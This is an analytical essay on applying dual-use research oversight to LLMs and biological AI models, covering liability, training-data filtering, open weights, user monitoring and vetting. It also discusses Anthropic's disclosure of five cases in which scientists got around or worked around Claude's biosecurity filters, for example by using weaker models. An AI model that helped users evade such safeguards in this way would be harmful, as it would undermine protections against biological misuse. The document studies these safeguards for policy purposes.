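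Grinbaum and Adomaitis think it is worth extending oversight of dual-use research to LLMs because the models are becoming cheap to build and adapt. They compare this with the catalogues of standard DNA parts that opened synthetic biology to amateurs. They also expect people to find misuses that current tests don't anticipate.

### Seven categories, translated

In 2007 the US biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, listed seven outcomes that should make reviewers look closely at an experiment. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote each of them for generative AI:

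| Outcome of a biology experiment | Version for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Helps people produce disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks |
| Undermines immunity or vaccines | Outpaces countermeasures such as fact-checking tools |
| Makes an agent resist treatment or escape detection | Behaves in unpredictable or undetectable ways |
| Makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Disguises malicious code or text, and produces harmful text faster than people can control it |
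| Changes which species an agent infects | Makes misuse cheap enough for many more people |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people and professions dependent on AI-generated content |
| Creates a new agent or brings back an extinct one | Develops new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

Some of these pairs work well, such as the one between a flood of text that overwhelms fact-checkers and a virus that gets past a vaccine. Others are loose, such as the one between the species a virus infects and the price of running a chatbot.

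The biological list is useful because most experiments don't meet any of its criteria, so reviewers can concentrate on the few that do. But almost any capable chatbot would meet most of the AI versions of those criteria. A reviewer who applied them would learn that LLMs are risky in general, but not which ones to worry about.

The AI versions also have little to do with biology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention weapons as a possible misuse, but their table is mostly about disinformation and cyberattacks. A developer could fix every problem in the right-hand column and still release a model that gives excellent advice on working with a dangerous virus. For biorisk, it would be better to keep the original seven outcomes and ask whether a model substantially helps someone achieve one of them.

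Grinbaum and Adomaitis don't want to ban LLM research. They think part of the DURC label's value is symbolic, because it would show that politicians take the technology's influence on society seriously. That symbolism may have been useful in 2023, but governments hardly need the reminder now.

### Biology or nuclear energy

People also compare AI with nuclear technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who work at a French atomic energy research centre, think biology is the better comparison. Building a nuclear weapon takes a major government effort and rare materials, such as uranium and plutonium, which international bodies monitor. Private companies and even individual researchers can develop LLMs, and anyone could already download Meta's Llama 2. Oversight therefore has to involve many more parties than a few governments.

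This describes open-weight models well. It fits the training of the most capable models less well, because that requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford and which are easier to track than laboratory equipment. A regulator could reasonably borrow from nuclear controls to find out who is training the largest models, and from the oversight of biology to deal with how people use them afterwards.

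### Other places to intervene

The bioethicist Julian Koplin, whom Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite, had also argued for treating AI text generators as a dual-use technology. His article, published in 2023 but written before the release of ChatGPT, is about fake news, fake reviews and careless low-quality text rather than pathogens. He argues that the amount of harm matters more than how it comes about, in reply to the objection that calling text generators "dual-use" stretches a term associated with mass killing.

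Koplin's most useful idea for biorisk is the "dual-use pipeline". Before a discovery can do harm, someone has to make it, malicious people have to get hold of it, and they have to use it effectively. Funders and ethics committees can act at the beginning, developers can control how they release a model, and governments can limit the damage at the end.

Koplin thought the AI debate focused too much on the release of models. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages to watch for misuse, but two master's students reproduced the largest version and put it online before the company released its own. Koplin compared this with the experience of the physicist Leo Szilard, who was still debating whether to publish work on the nuclear chain reaction when a French team published a similar discovery.

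For pathogens, the later stages of the pipeline include screening DNA orders. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking US lawmakers to make such screening mandatory, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Screening has the advantage of working whichever LLM an attacker used, if any. It also puts the burden on companies other than LLM developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

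### Responsibility along the chain

A chatbot's answer depends on the people who choose the training data, those who build the model or its safeguards, any companies that offer the model through their own products, and the user who asks the question. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want agreed criteria for sharing responsibility among them. They oppose making the manufacturer responsible for everything a model might ever do, and suggest limiting the manufacturer's responsibility as we limit parents' responsibility for their children.

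Comparing developers to parents is a little odd, because children gradually take over responsibility from their parents, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis insist that a chatbot can't be responsible for anything. Any responsibility the developer gives up has to go to other people. In a biological attack, most of it would go to the attacker, which is fair but does nothing to prevent the attack.

People who share responsibility for a harm can each be fully responsible for it, though. In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, Seumas Miller gives the example of five men who each stab a sixth man once. Each is fully responsible for the death, even if no single wound was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Miller adds that people may have no responsibility for a harm that is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's decisions. That would probably excuse a virologist whose old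 paper ended up in the training data, but it is less likely to excuse a company whose own tests showed that its model could help someone misuse that paper.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis make fairly modest practical recommendations. They say developers should test models for deliberate abuse, have independent people look for unintended harm, and publish the results with the model. Developers should also check the quality of their training data, watermark AI-written text, and avoid filtering so heavily that the language becomes sterile. Independent testing is the most relevant of these to biorisk. A watermark could help expose propaganda, but it would not make accurate advice about a virus any less dangerous. Their advice about training data concerns bias and accuracy, not the removal of dangerous biology.

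### A general-purpose model has no single experiment to review

A DURC review starts from the plan for an experiment, but LLM developers usually aren't trying to produce a particular biological result, so reviewers have no equivalent plan to read. The benefits are hard to assess for the same reason. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite an analysis that identified 21 types of harm from language models, and admit that the benefits are difficult to quantify.

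One reply is that a different kind of review, of the finished model before its release, would serve the same purpose. Reviewers would assess what the model can help people do, and could then recommend stronger safeguards, limits on who may use it, or keeping its weights private.

Reviewers might not have to wait for the finished model, because the DURC definition is based on what people can reasonably anticipate. If a company's last model outperformed most virologists on troubleshooting questions, the company can reasonably anticipate that the next one will too. By this standard, every leading LLM would need a review. This is less excessive than it sounds, because only a few companies make these models, while biologists propose thousands of experiments every year.

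A model can also change after its review, when developers train it further or connect it to new tools. Reviewers would have to reassess it regularly, as they already do in biology. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 requires institutions to re-evaluate approved projects at least once a year.

### The burden on small and open groups

Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that DURC rules could obstruct the publication of models online and burden little-known research teams most. A university group that can't hire people to handle a review, as a large company can, might drop the project. They also worry about bureaucracy. Earlier US guidelines called for scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across 14 categories of possible damage. A working biologist would probably struggle to do this well.

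One way to protect small groups is to review only models above a certain size. A 2023 executive order from the Biden administration similarly required developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequences using more than 10²³ computing operations. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) recount in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*.

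A computing threshold is easy to check and exempts most small projects. But the amount of computing used to train a model doesn't directly measure its danger, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing. A small model built for one worrying purpose could also be riskier than a much larger one. Team size is a poor guide too, since a dangerous open-weight model is equally hard to recall whether three students or a large company released it.

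### Whether scientists can judge their own work

Grinbaum and Adomaitis leave open whether oversight should be compulsory and suggest that voluntary commitments or an industry body might be enough. Bioethicists had already debated this question in biology. In *A tale of two studies* (2007), Selgelid argued that some research should remain unpublished, but that scientists are not in a position to know which, because most know little about terrorism or national security. Selgelid did not trust government alone to balance the interests either.

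David Resnik was more optimistic, arguing in *Can Scientists Regulate the Publication of Dual Use Research?* (2010) that scientists can regulate dual-use research, provided they are committed to effective policies and a culture of shared responsibility.

Most journals seem to have fallen well short of this condition. Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% (about 12) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. One editor appeared to think that a "dual-use policy" meant two methods of peer review. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes a similar problem in laboratories. Oversight often relies on lead researchers to flag their own projects, but many studies have found that few scientists are aware of the issue, and those who are aware have a stake in whether their work is flagged.

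German institutions had the same disagreement. The national ethics council recommended legislation, while the National Academy of Sciences and the main research funder preferred self-regulation and suggested having existing research ethics committees provide the oversight. Salloch objected that society lets professions regulate themselves because of their expertise, so their authority extends only as far as that expertise. Research ethics committees mainly assess studies that involve people or their tissue and data, and a committee of doctors, a lawyer and an ethicist may know nothing about biological weapons. Salloch concluded that biosecurity needs both professional self-regulation and legal oversight.

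This argument is even stronger for AI developers, who usually aren't experts in biology or security. The leading companies have hired people who are, but those experts work for a business that wants to sell the model. AI researchers have also tried to regulate themselves, as scientists do. *Thorny Roses* (2023) used a survey of language-technology researchers to write a definition of dual use and a checklist for the ethics reviews that conferences already run. A checklist may help researchers who haven't thought about misuse, but it can't do much to stop a company that has thought about it and wants to go ahead, especially if the company never submits its model to a conference.

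Selgelid's argument therefore seems stronger in the case of LLMs. That doesn't mean officials should review models alone, since most of the people who understand how to test LLMs work for the companies that develop them. Koplin, drawing on Selgelid, suggests a panel of officials, computer scientists, security experts and ethicists.

### A narrower review for biological models

Pannu and colleagues also start from the DURC categories, but they ask whether an AI model could help someone make a virus more transmissible, rather than looking for a digital equivalent of such a virus. This gives reviewers a specific capability to test for before developers release a model.

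Pannu and colleagues want testing to begin with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic or to similar outbreaks in animals or plants. Poisons and diseases that don't spread can kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting. Testing for every conceivable biological accident or crime would take an enormous amount of work, so they want reviewers to use "a scalpel rather than an ax".

They would also judge models by what they can do rather than by whether they contain information about the pathogens on an official list. Biologists increasingly work with parts taken from different organisms, and a model might help someone create a threat that nobody has listed. But a list is easier to follow because capabilities are harder to define, and reviewers may disagree about how much a model has to help before it counts.

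Pannu and colleagues focus their proposal on models trained on biological data, not chatbots. They point out that most published safety studies had examined LLMs, and that nobody outside the developers had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, would start the review even earlier, before anyone builds the model. It would begin if developers could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous capability, or if they planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers would assess the risks and the benefits, combine the two assessments, and recommend precautions in proportion to the result. Pannu, Hanke and two other researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worked on both this proposal and the earlier one, so the two aren't independent.

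An early review is less burdensome for everyone, because developers can leave out certain data or plan for restricted access before they have worked on the project for a year. It also comes before the pressure to publish, which matters because many teams release their models with open weights. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models that found fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. They expect only a small fraction of models would need a full review.

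Hanke and colleagues' proposal relies on university researchers to flag their own models, so it has the weakness that critics found in DURC. Funders would check again when they read grant applications. The process would be voluntary at first. If it proved useful and feasible, it would become compulsory for models that could cause pandemic-level harm. Until then, the least careful developers could skip it.

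Hanke and colleagues say their approach suits biological models better than general-purpose AI, because developers often build a biological model for one known purpose, while an LLM may acquire unintended dangerous abilities. They regard testing and built-in safeguards as the established approach for LLMs. But they admit that large, general biological models are also hard to judge in advance. As biological models become more general, the difference between them and LLMs will probably shrink.

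### Where US rules stand in late 2026

For a while, US policy was moving towards covering AI models. A 2024 policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) recommended that institutions voluntarily review computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous new agent. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

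The replacement came out on July 28, 2026, nearly 11 months after that deadline (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). It does very little about AI. Its main prohibition covers "research with a biological agent", and an LLM is not a biological agent. The prohibition does apply if researchers use a computer to design a dangerous agent and then propose to make it. The policy explicitly does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

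The policy does mention information hazards among the harms that can make an experiment too dangerous to fund. Reviewers could therefore consider whether LLMs would make a published result easier to misuse. That would be a sensible way to account for LLMs, but it would restrict the biologist, not the AI company.

Like Pannu and colleagues, the officials who wrote the policy moved away from lists of pathogens towards a broader judgement of risk. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording could make the rules harder to follow. Much depends on the guidance that funding agencies had until November 17 to issue. Universities and other institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their review committees.

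Adding LLMs to this policy would achieve little. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years, which is a serious threat to a university laboratory but hardly matters to an AI company funded by investment and sales. Grinbaum and Adomaitis had already given this as a reason why DURC rules might lack "teeth" for AI.

The funding rules don't apply to foreign governments' laboratories either. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. The company linked significant dual-use research to "state actors of concern", but said intent was difficult to determine.

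The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but Pannu and colleagues note that it exempts models used only for scientific research. American AI companies still consult federal officials about such risks voluntarily. Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for the government to review new models itself, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government would probably need a new law to make review of privately funded models compulsory. The officials behind the July policy acknowledge that they need one even to stop all dangerous gain-of-function experiments.

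## Who should have access, who is watched and who is liable

The US rules on risky biology hardly reach AI companies, but in 2023 D’Alessandro and colleagues ended their commentary with four proposals, three of which would bind AI developers whether or not they take public money:

1. Developers would have to submit biomedical tools to independent experts for testing before release.
2. Developers would be liable for damage from reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of their models.
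3. A presidential order would strengthen biosecurity and information security at US laboratories that work under federal biosafety rules.
4. Developers would have to report their training data in enough detail to show which biochemical tasks a model had met in training.

The case for outside testing is that a company shouldn't be the only judge of the safety of a product it sells. But the proposal covers "biomedical tools", and general chatbots, which alarmed people in the MIT exercise, aren't sold as biomedical tools. It would also only require developers to submit to a test, and D'Alessandro and colleagues don't say what should happen if the result is bad.

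Their point about laboratories deserves more attention than it has had. They found only one mention of information security in the 2020 edition of the main US biosafety guidance, and nothing about protecting computational tools. Withholding a dangerous sequence from a journal achieves little if someone can steal it from the laboratory's network. A presidential order could address this, but the next president could revoke it, as happened to the Biden administration's order on AI.

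Disclosing training data would help regulators judge what a developer should have foreseen and check whether it had removed the material it promised to remove. Disclosure is a poor substitute for testing, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from a list of its sources. A public list of the most worrying sources could also be an attention hazard. D'Alessandro and colleagues wanted the disclosures to go to federal agencies, which would mostly avoid that problem.

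They left bioethicists to weigh privacy against security, liability against medical innovation, and the benefits of new biomedical tools against the risk of catastrophe.

### Liability and medical innovation

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. D'Alessandro and colleagues asked for a "strong product liability regime", which would be milder because courts would hear what reasonable efforts a developer had made to prevent misuse. They thought this would reward safety research and caution.

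One advantage of liability over detailed regulation is that officials don't need to know which safeguard works best. Developers usually know more than officials do, and liability gives them a financial reason to find out.

That reason weakens when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $10 million and removes a one-in-50,000 chance of a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage. The safeguard is worth $20 million to society, so the company should buy it. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, the safeguard saves it only $2 million in expected damages. A company that considered only its own finances would not buy it, even under strict liability. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to cover pandemics.

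Victims would also have to show that a particular model made a difference. This could be difficult because the attacker might have used several models as well as textbooks, and might be dead. Courts could infer from saved conversations that the model helped, but then the developer's liability would depend partly on how much it had chosen to record.

A company that sells an AI research tool collects only a small part of the value of any cure the tool leads to. If it had to pay for all the harm its tools caused, it would withdraw some that do more good than harm, and patients would miss out on treatments without knowing it. University groups would probably be the first to stop offering such tools, since they have neither large revenues nor insurers.

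Lawmakers could protect developers from some legal claims if their models pass an independent test. This would make liability more predictable, but protected developers would have less reason to look for dangers that the test doesn't cover. Without this protection, developers might avoid looking for dangers at all, because documenting a dangerous ability would make it hard to argue later that misuse was unforeseeable. Liability therefore works better alongside compulsory outside testing than alone. It also seems better suited to a local poisoning, where a large company could compensate the victims, than to a pandemic, which governments have to prevent because nobody could compensate the victims.

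### Where a restriction can act

How much benefit a developer gives up to reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on what it restricts. Withholding a model from everyone loses nearly all of its medical value, while a narrow filter may lose very little. Campbell and colleagues distinguish safeguards that act on the data, the model and its answers. With LLMs, developers can also choose who gets access and whether to release the weights.

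| What the developer restricts | Main cost to legitimate research | Whether the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Everyone loses the missing knowledge, including vaccine researchers | Only by further training or a second model |
| Answers | The filter blocks some harmless questions | Yes, by adjusting the filter |
| Users | Paperwork, delay, loss of privacy, and exclusion of some scientists | Yes, by changing who qualifies |
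| Release of weights | Outsiders can't inspect, adapt or privately run the model | A developer can release weights later but can't recall them |

Dangerous questions are rare, so even an accurate filter on a chatbot's answers mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions about pathogens, and 100 of them come from someone planning harm. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 99 harmful questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the blocked questions would be legitimate. That may be acceptable if a blocked question delays a scientist by ten minutes and answering a harmful one could contribute to a pandemic. It is harder to justify if the filter repeatedly stops the same laboratory from working on a vaccine.

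### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove text about hazardous biology before training, so that a model never learns it. They hope the protection will last even when other people have the weights and can train the model further.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on LLMs. The researchers filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data and found that the models' general abilities did not suffer. The filtered models did poorly on questions chosen as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, even after further training meant to restore that knowledge on as much as 300 million tokens of text, roughly 2,500 books. The researchers also found that filtering worked well in combination with a safeguard added after training.

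This is the best evidence so far that a developer could publish a model's weights without publishing much hazardous biology. But a score on stand-in questions doesn't show how much less help a novice would get in a laboratory, and someone with more text and computing power could train the model for longer. Filtering also gives little protection against documents that a user supplies, so it can't replace every other safeguard.

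Filtering pretraining data may work better as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. The trend is encouraging, but it may not extend to leading models, which are far larger.

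Filtering training data has become the usual safeguard for biological design tools that are released openly. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and related organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. According to the 2026 study of protein models, they did so before anyone had tested how well filtering resists tampering in biological models.

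Campbell and colleagues found that leaving sensitive data out of their chemistry models worked poorly, and they tested adding errors to it as an alternative. The errors also reduced accuracy on other molecules, by an amount that depended on how much of the data was sensitive. The test used a harmless property, how readily a molecule dissolves in a fatty liquid compared with water. When they treated a tenth of the data as sensitive, the strongest errors eliminated the model's accuracy on sensitive molecules and reduced it by only 12% on the rest. When they treated half the data as sensitive, accuracy fell by 77% on sensitive molecules and 38% on the rest.

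A 38% loss is serious, because chemists can use the same kind of model to find out that a promising drug is poisonous. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as "sensitive". Campbell and colleagues suggest starting from the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention and revising the definition through regular discussion among scientists, security specialists and the public. They don't expect the method to stop a state, which could produce its own data.

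A developer can withhold a dual-use ability from some users and leave it available to others. The study of protein models describes a training method that produces two versions of a model, one with the ability and one without, so that a developer could give the first only to trusted users. This would spare vaccine researchers much of the loss, provided somebody can identify them.

### The ethics of releasing weights

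Open-weight models avoid many of the problems that restrictions cause. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to a company, a scientist can study how it works, and a laboratory in a poor country can use it without anyone's approval. No company can later raise the price or withdraw access. People who value free inquiry have good reason to prefer open-weight models to a system in which a few firms decide who may ask about viruses.

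The same features stop the developer from watching for misuse and make a mistake permanent. This makes it more valuable to wait before releasing weights, though it doesn't mean that developers should never release them.

In an invented example, a model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would also do 100 units of harm a year. A year of study would show whether it is dangerous.

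| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release the weights now | 50 |
| Study the model for a year, then release the weights if it is safe | 85.5 |
| Run it as a company-controlled service now, and withdraw it after a year if it is dangerous | 90.5 |

Waiting to release the weights is better than releasing them immediately, because it avoids nine years in which nobody could withdraw a dangerous model. A simple comparison of benefits and harms would still support immediate release, since it does more good than harm on average. For the company's own service, it is better to start immediately.

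The example assumes that a year of study would settle the question, which is optimistic after the Active Site trial. If researchers learned nothing in that year, waiting would only delay the benefits. The example also leaves out the similar models that people can already download.

A demanding liability rule would most affect developers who release their models openly. People predictably remove safeguards from open-weight models, so misuse is reasonably foreseeable, and the original developer might have to pay for harm done with a modified version it never saw. Some would welcome this as a deterrent, but it would also discourage a university from publishing a small, carefully filtered model, probably the kind of open release society should most want to keep.

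### Five cases from September 2026

Most of the debate has been about novices, but the most detailed public account of real use is about trained scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. It described the users as working scientists but did not claim that they meant harm.

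Two cases concerned work that could make a virus more dangerous. In one, a filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. The application gave the impression of civilian research, but the plan was to do the work at a military institute. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments. Because of the filters on Anthropic's stronger models, this researcher used only its weakest ones, which the company judged had given limited, mainly clerical help.

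The filters did not block the work in the other three cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for a study that could help people weaken a virus or keep it dangerous. Another was developing software to design medicines, including painkillers, from natural toxins, and the software could also have proposed harmful compounds. The fifth user was redesigning toxins by computer for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, which could indicate a secret weapons project or ordinary confidentiality.

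Anthropic said that its filter had worked as intended, because it was designed mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. These users were experts working on new compounds or on questions with an obvious medical use. The company argued that nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from such technical requests, so a filter "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is trusted access, in which the company vets users first.

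The first half of this argument is convincing, because two scientists can ask the same question for opposite reasons, and even a filter that interpreted the wording perfectly could not distinguish between them. The second half doesn't quite follow. Trusted access adds information about who is asking, but the people in these cases already had scientific jobs, and at least some had the support of credible institutions. Vetting would have excluded them only if the company had also distrusted their institutions or governments.

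Anthropic also warned that capable attackers disguise their aims as ordinary science, and that some researchers may not know what their own work is for. Its example was the Soviet weapons programme, where most scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research. The history supports the warning, but reasoning this way about individuals is dangerous. If openly malicious requests are suspicious and innocent-looking ones may come from a more sophisticated attacker, a scientist can do little to appear innocent.

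Some press coverage dropped Anthropic's qualifications. The headline of Ian Carlos Campbell's Engadget article, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026), went further than Anthropic did. The company had searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which it described as ordinary civilian science. CNN's McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity". Anonymity protected the scientists from retaliation but also meant they couldn't give their side.

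Other reactions were about who should make these decisions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that it is uncomfortable for companies to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". The AP article, carried by WDBO as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, also mentions that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that autumn. McPhillips noted that AI companies were largely policing themselves.

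Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account. The company chose the five cases, assessed how much its own models had helped, and recommended a kind of access that it could sell. But it also disclosed facts that a company interested only in publicity might have left out. Three of the projects went largely unblocked, and the people behind the blocked grant application regained access within days of the company's ban. Anthropic also said that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats.

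The cases are decent evidence that trained scientists, some on state-supported projects, find these models useful enough to get around a ban. They provide no evidence that anyone made a weapon, and little evidence about whether a novice could. If companies were liable for every foreseeable misuse, they might be reluctant to publish even this much about misuse, since a plaintiff could quote it in court.

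### Watching the users

D'Alessandro and colleagues asked how far governments should sacrifice privacy to watch "those suspected of biomedical malfeasance". Watching a suspect is the easier case, because courts already know how to authorise it. AI companies usually have no suspect, so they would have to monitor all their users to find one.

The best argument for monitoring is that a series of requests can be alarming even when no single request is. A filter that judges each message separately would miss the pattern, but an investigator with several weeks of messages might see it. For this reason, Anthropic wants companies to keep users' data and check accounts and institutions, in addition to filtering answers. It says AI companies can see threats that even governments can't, and that early warning could allow diplomacy or, in extreme cases, police action.

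The company added that in the fifth case, researchers had accidentally disclosed secrets useful for defence. A security official would see that as a benefit, but it also means that a private company may read a scientist's unpublished results, draw conclusions about the scientist's government and pass them on. Foreign governments could reasonably regard this as spying and tell their scientists to use models from elsewhere, which nobody may be monitoring for misuse.

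Confidentiality also has a scientific purpose. Researchers need somewhere to try out half-formed ideas, including worrying ones, and monitoring would draw the most attention to those who study dangerous pathogens to prevent outbreaks. Most of the people it flagged would be innocent, for the same reason that most blocked questions would be harmless. But a false alarm is worse than a wrongly blocked question, because the person flagged could lose a job or a visa.

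Medical confidentiality is a partial model. In many countries, doctors may break it to prevent serious harm to someone else. An AI company could let people read conversations only after an automated system had flagged them, delete the rest after a fixed time, and require strong evidence before telling the authorities. An outside auditor could check that it followed these rules. The comparison is limited because doctors usually act on a fairly clear threat, and none of the five scientists had made one.

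OpenAI seems to monitor users less once it has vetted them more thoroughly. It sells GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research, at two levels of access. The Research level includes its newest biological model, and the Discovery level offers an older one for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that Discovery has stricter monitoring and that moving up to Research requires a further review.

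This trade-off is reasonable for a large institution that can complete the extra review. But universities may get less privacy than companies, because OpenAI's privacy terms for large organisations don't automatically apply to its academic plan. Approval to use GPT-Rosalind also doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from retaining data.

### Who gets vetted, and by whom

OpenAI decides who may use GPT-Rosalind. A member of its team reviews each application form, and the first principle in OpenAI's *Request access* is that the applying organisation does legitimate scientific research. When the model came out in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply, according to Lab Manager's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind to Accelerate Research and Drug Discovery*. They had to show that their research had clear public benefits and accept terms on preventing misuse. In September,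 OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

The academic programme followed on October 15. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* offers free access to eligible laboratories, which must be at US universities. The head of the laboratory or a designated lead applies, and approval covers only that laboratory.

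Vetting a laboratory makes its head responsible for the people in it, who are easier to supervise than strangers on the internet. But vetting can't rule out misuse by an insider. The US-based microbiologist suspected of sending the anthrax letters presumably worked in a laboratory that would have passed it. Vetting also relies on laboratory heads to vouch for their own groups, much as the rules for dual-use research of concern rely on them to flag their own projects.

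The restriction to one country is harder to defend. A university in Kenya or Brazil can apply for GPT-Rosalind as an organisation, but it would have to pay, while a much richer American university may get it free. Many of the countries with the fewest research resources also have the most infectious disease. A US laboratory can't share its access with a colleague abroad, because approval covers only internal work by authorised staff.

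OpenAI has shown that it can run an academic programme worldwide. In November 2026, its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offered up to 200,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT. The most obvious explanations for the difference are that a specialised biological model carries more risk and that an American company can check American universities more easily. OpenAI may also want to test the sponsored plan at home first. These are fair reasons for a temporary limit, but the people who lose most from it have done nothing to justify their exclusion.

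The case for excluding a country is stronger when its government may be running a weapons programme. Even an honest scientist there may be unable to refuse when the state asks for the results, and a foreign company cannot inspect the laboratory. A rule based on location is also easy to apply and doesn't require accusing any individual.

But location is a crude test. Most of the research that Anthropic found at institutions it linked to adversarial states was ordinary civilian science. The company banned the two toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, not because it had established that their work was dangerous. A scientist doing the same research on painkillers in a supported country would not have broken those rules. Exclusion may also push honest scientists towards models with weaker safeguards and make it harder for countries to cooperate when an outbreak begins.

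Judging each institution separately would be more accurate, but it would favour famous universities over small ones and people without an institution. It would also give a few American companies influence over which foreign laboratories count as legitimate, and those companies have to consider the US government. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes trusted access for selected US government and allied partners, which makes sense for biodefence but won't persuade other countries that OpenAI is a neutral gatekeeper.

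An independent body, perhaps with scientists from the countries that companies now exclude, would be better placed to make these decisions. It could publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals. An approved laboratory could then use several companies' models without a separate review by each. But one mistaken approval would open all of those models at once, so the body would need the power to withdraw approval quickly.
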